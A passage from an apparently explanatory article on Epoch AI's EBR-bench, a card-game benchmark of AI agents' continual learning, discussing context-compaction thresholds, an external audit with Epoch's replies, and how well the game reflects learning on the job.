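| GPT-5.6 Sol | +0.4 | +0.1 |
| Claude Fable 5 | −11.9 | −2.5 |

Compacting earlier helped GPT-5.5 about as much as it hurt Fable 5. Each change was as large as the gain of two to three objectives that most leading models later made through practice. No single compaction threshold would have suited both models, and choosing one of the two thresholds would have shifted their relative scores by about 25 points.

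More context isn't always better, even for an agent that has to remember earlier games. Perhaps GPT-5.5 loses track of the main points in a very long conversation, and a summary helps it refocus on them. The effect also depends on the task. Opus 4.8 did better on EdgeBench with a context of a million tokens than with 200,000, but on EBR-bench it did slightly better with the lower threshold.

Epoch has changed its policy three times. It used 250,000 tokens at launch, switched to the high threshold on 27 July, and from 11 August ran both and reported the better result. Since 22 September it has used 250,000 for every model except the Claude Fable series, the only one it found to benefit significantly from more. Epoch still reports the better of the two results for older models, which gives them a slight advantage because the higher of two noisy averages tends to be a little too high even when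 the setting makes no difference.

### The audit and Epoch's replies

Epoch paid an independent organisation, Generality Labs, to audit the original version of the benchmark in July. In the passages Epoch quotes, the auditors called the game "extremely well constructed" but said that as a test of continual learning the benchmark "frustrates and weakens itself through under-eliciting", meaning that the set-up brings out less than the models can do. They saw agents fill their notes with irrelevant anecdotes instead of long-term strategy and leave contradictions in place. They also found a bug in the game software, which Epoch fixed on 27 August.

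| Suggestion | Epoch's reply |
|---|---|
| Run agents without notes or without compaction, to see what each contributes | Uses runs of two playthroughs instead, which greatly reduce both |
| Make agents reorganise their notes regularly | Declined, because keeping notes in order is part of the ability it wants to measure |
| Allow many more playthroughs | Tried 18, then stopped because the extra games cost a lot and had little effect |
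| Warn agents before compaction and time it to fit the stages of the game | Declined, because coping with compaction is an important ability in long tasks |
| Use the same compaction method for every model | Declined, although it found the idea compelling, because customers would use each company's own method |

Epoch's answer to the first suggestion is reasonable. Agents compact their context several times within a single playthrough, so removing notes and compaction would hurt their play even in the first game. Shortening the run removes most of the experience but leaves these tools in place. However, it can't show whether an agent improved through its notes or its summaries, which is what the auditors wanted to know.

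The replies about notes and warnings are harder to judge because their merit depends on what the score is for. An employer who uses an agent without special instructions will care whether it tidies its own notes. Someone who wants to know the most a model can learn should give it all reasonable help. Epoch concedes that EBR-bench probably doesn't measure that upper limit, so the July results show only that the models didn't learn in this set-up. Epoch looked for easy improvements at launch by briefly letting models run code and by trying Claude Code and Codex as harnesses, but found no significant gain.

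EBR-bench's position on compaction is similar to OpenAI's in the ARC-AGI-3 dispute and has the same drawback. When one agent learns more than another, part of the difference may be due to a better compaction method.

### From a board game to a job

Epoch AI treats the game as a stand-in for learning on the job because it considers working something out from scratch to be much the same activity in a game, a new job or a new area of science. EBR-bench does share some features with work that are missing from short puzzles. A player makes plans that take hours to produce results, and has to decide which of many experiences are worth writing down.

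But the game is also much more orderly than most jobs. It has a complete rulebook and always starts from the same point, and the agent gets eight practice games without penalty, while few workers can repeat the same week over and over. A model that can't improve under these conditions may well struggle to learn in an office, although the July failures may have had as much to do with fatigue and deck-building as with learning in general. Success in the game is weaker evidence about work than failure is. Fable 5.2 is one of the three models that Ou says improve substantially, but it was also among the six that Hong found below Epoch's standard for an employee. Those results don't conflict, because Hong tested how well the models did the work, not whether they got better at it.

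One game also can't show how an agent's learning varies from task to task. In Continual Learning Bench, the best agent's gain ranged from 3% in poker to 71% in sales forecasting. If the benchmark had included only poker, that agent would have seemed hardly able to learn.

Training on games could further weaken the link between learning this game and learning a job. Epoch AI thinks focused training would probably raise scores on Earthborne Rangers and similar games, and that AI companies have simply not made it a priority. Models are already improving quickly at other card games. Epoch AI reports that in Slay the Spire they went within months from barely winning to winning more than 90% of games at the easiest setting and up to 20% at the hardest. General skill at card games would raise an agent's score in both long and short runs, so subtracting one from the other would largely remove its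 effect from the learning score. The subtraction would not remove the effect of habits that help only with practice, such as trying several decks early on. A model could learn those habits from training on games and still be no better at learning a company's accounts.

Learning on the job also matters for safety. Epoch AI points out that an agent that learns from experience could acquire dangerous capabilities after its release, making them harder for its developer to detect beforehand. A test of the agent's first attempt would miss them, so a developer worried about this needs to know how capable the agent is after practice, which a headline score like EBR-bench's measures.
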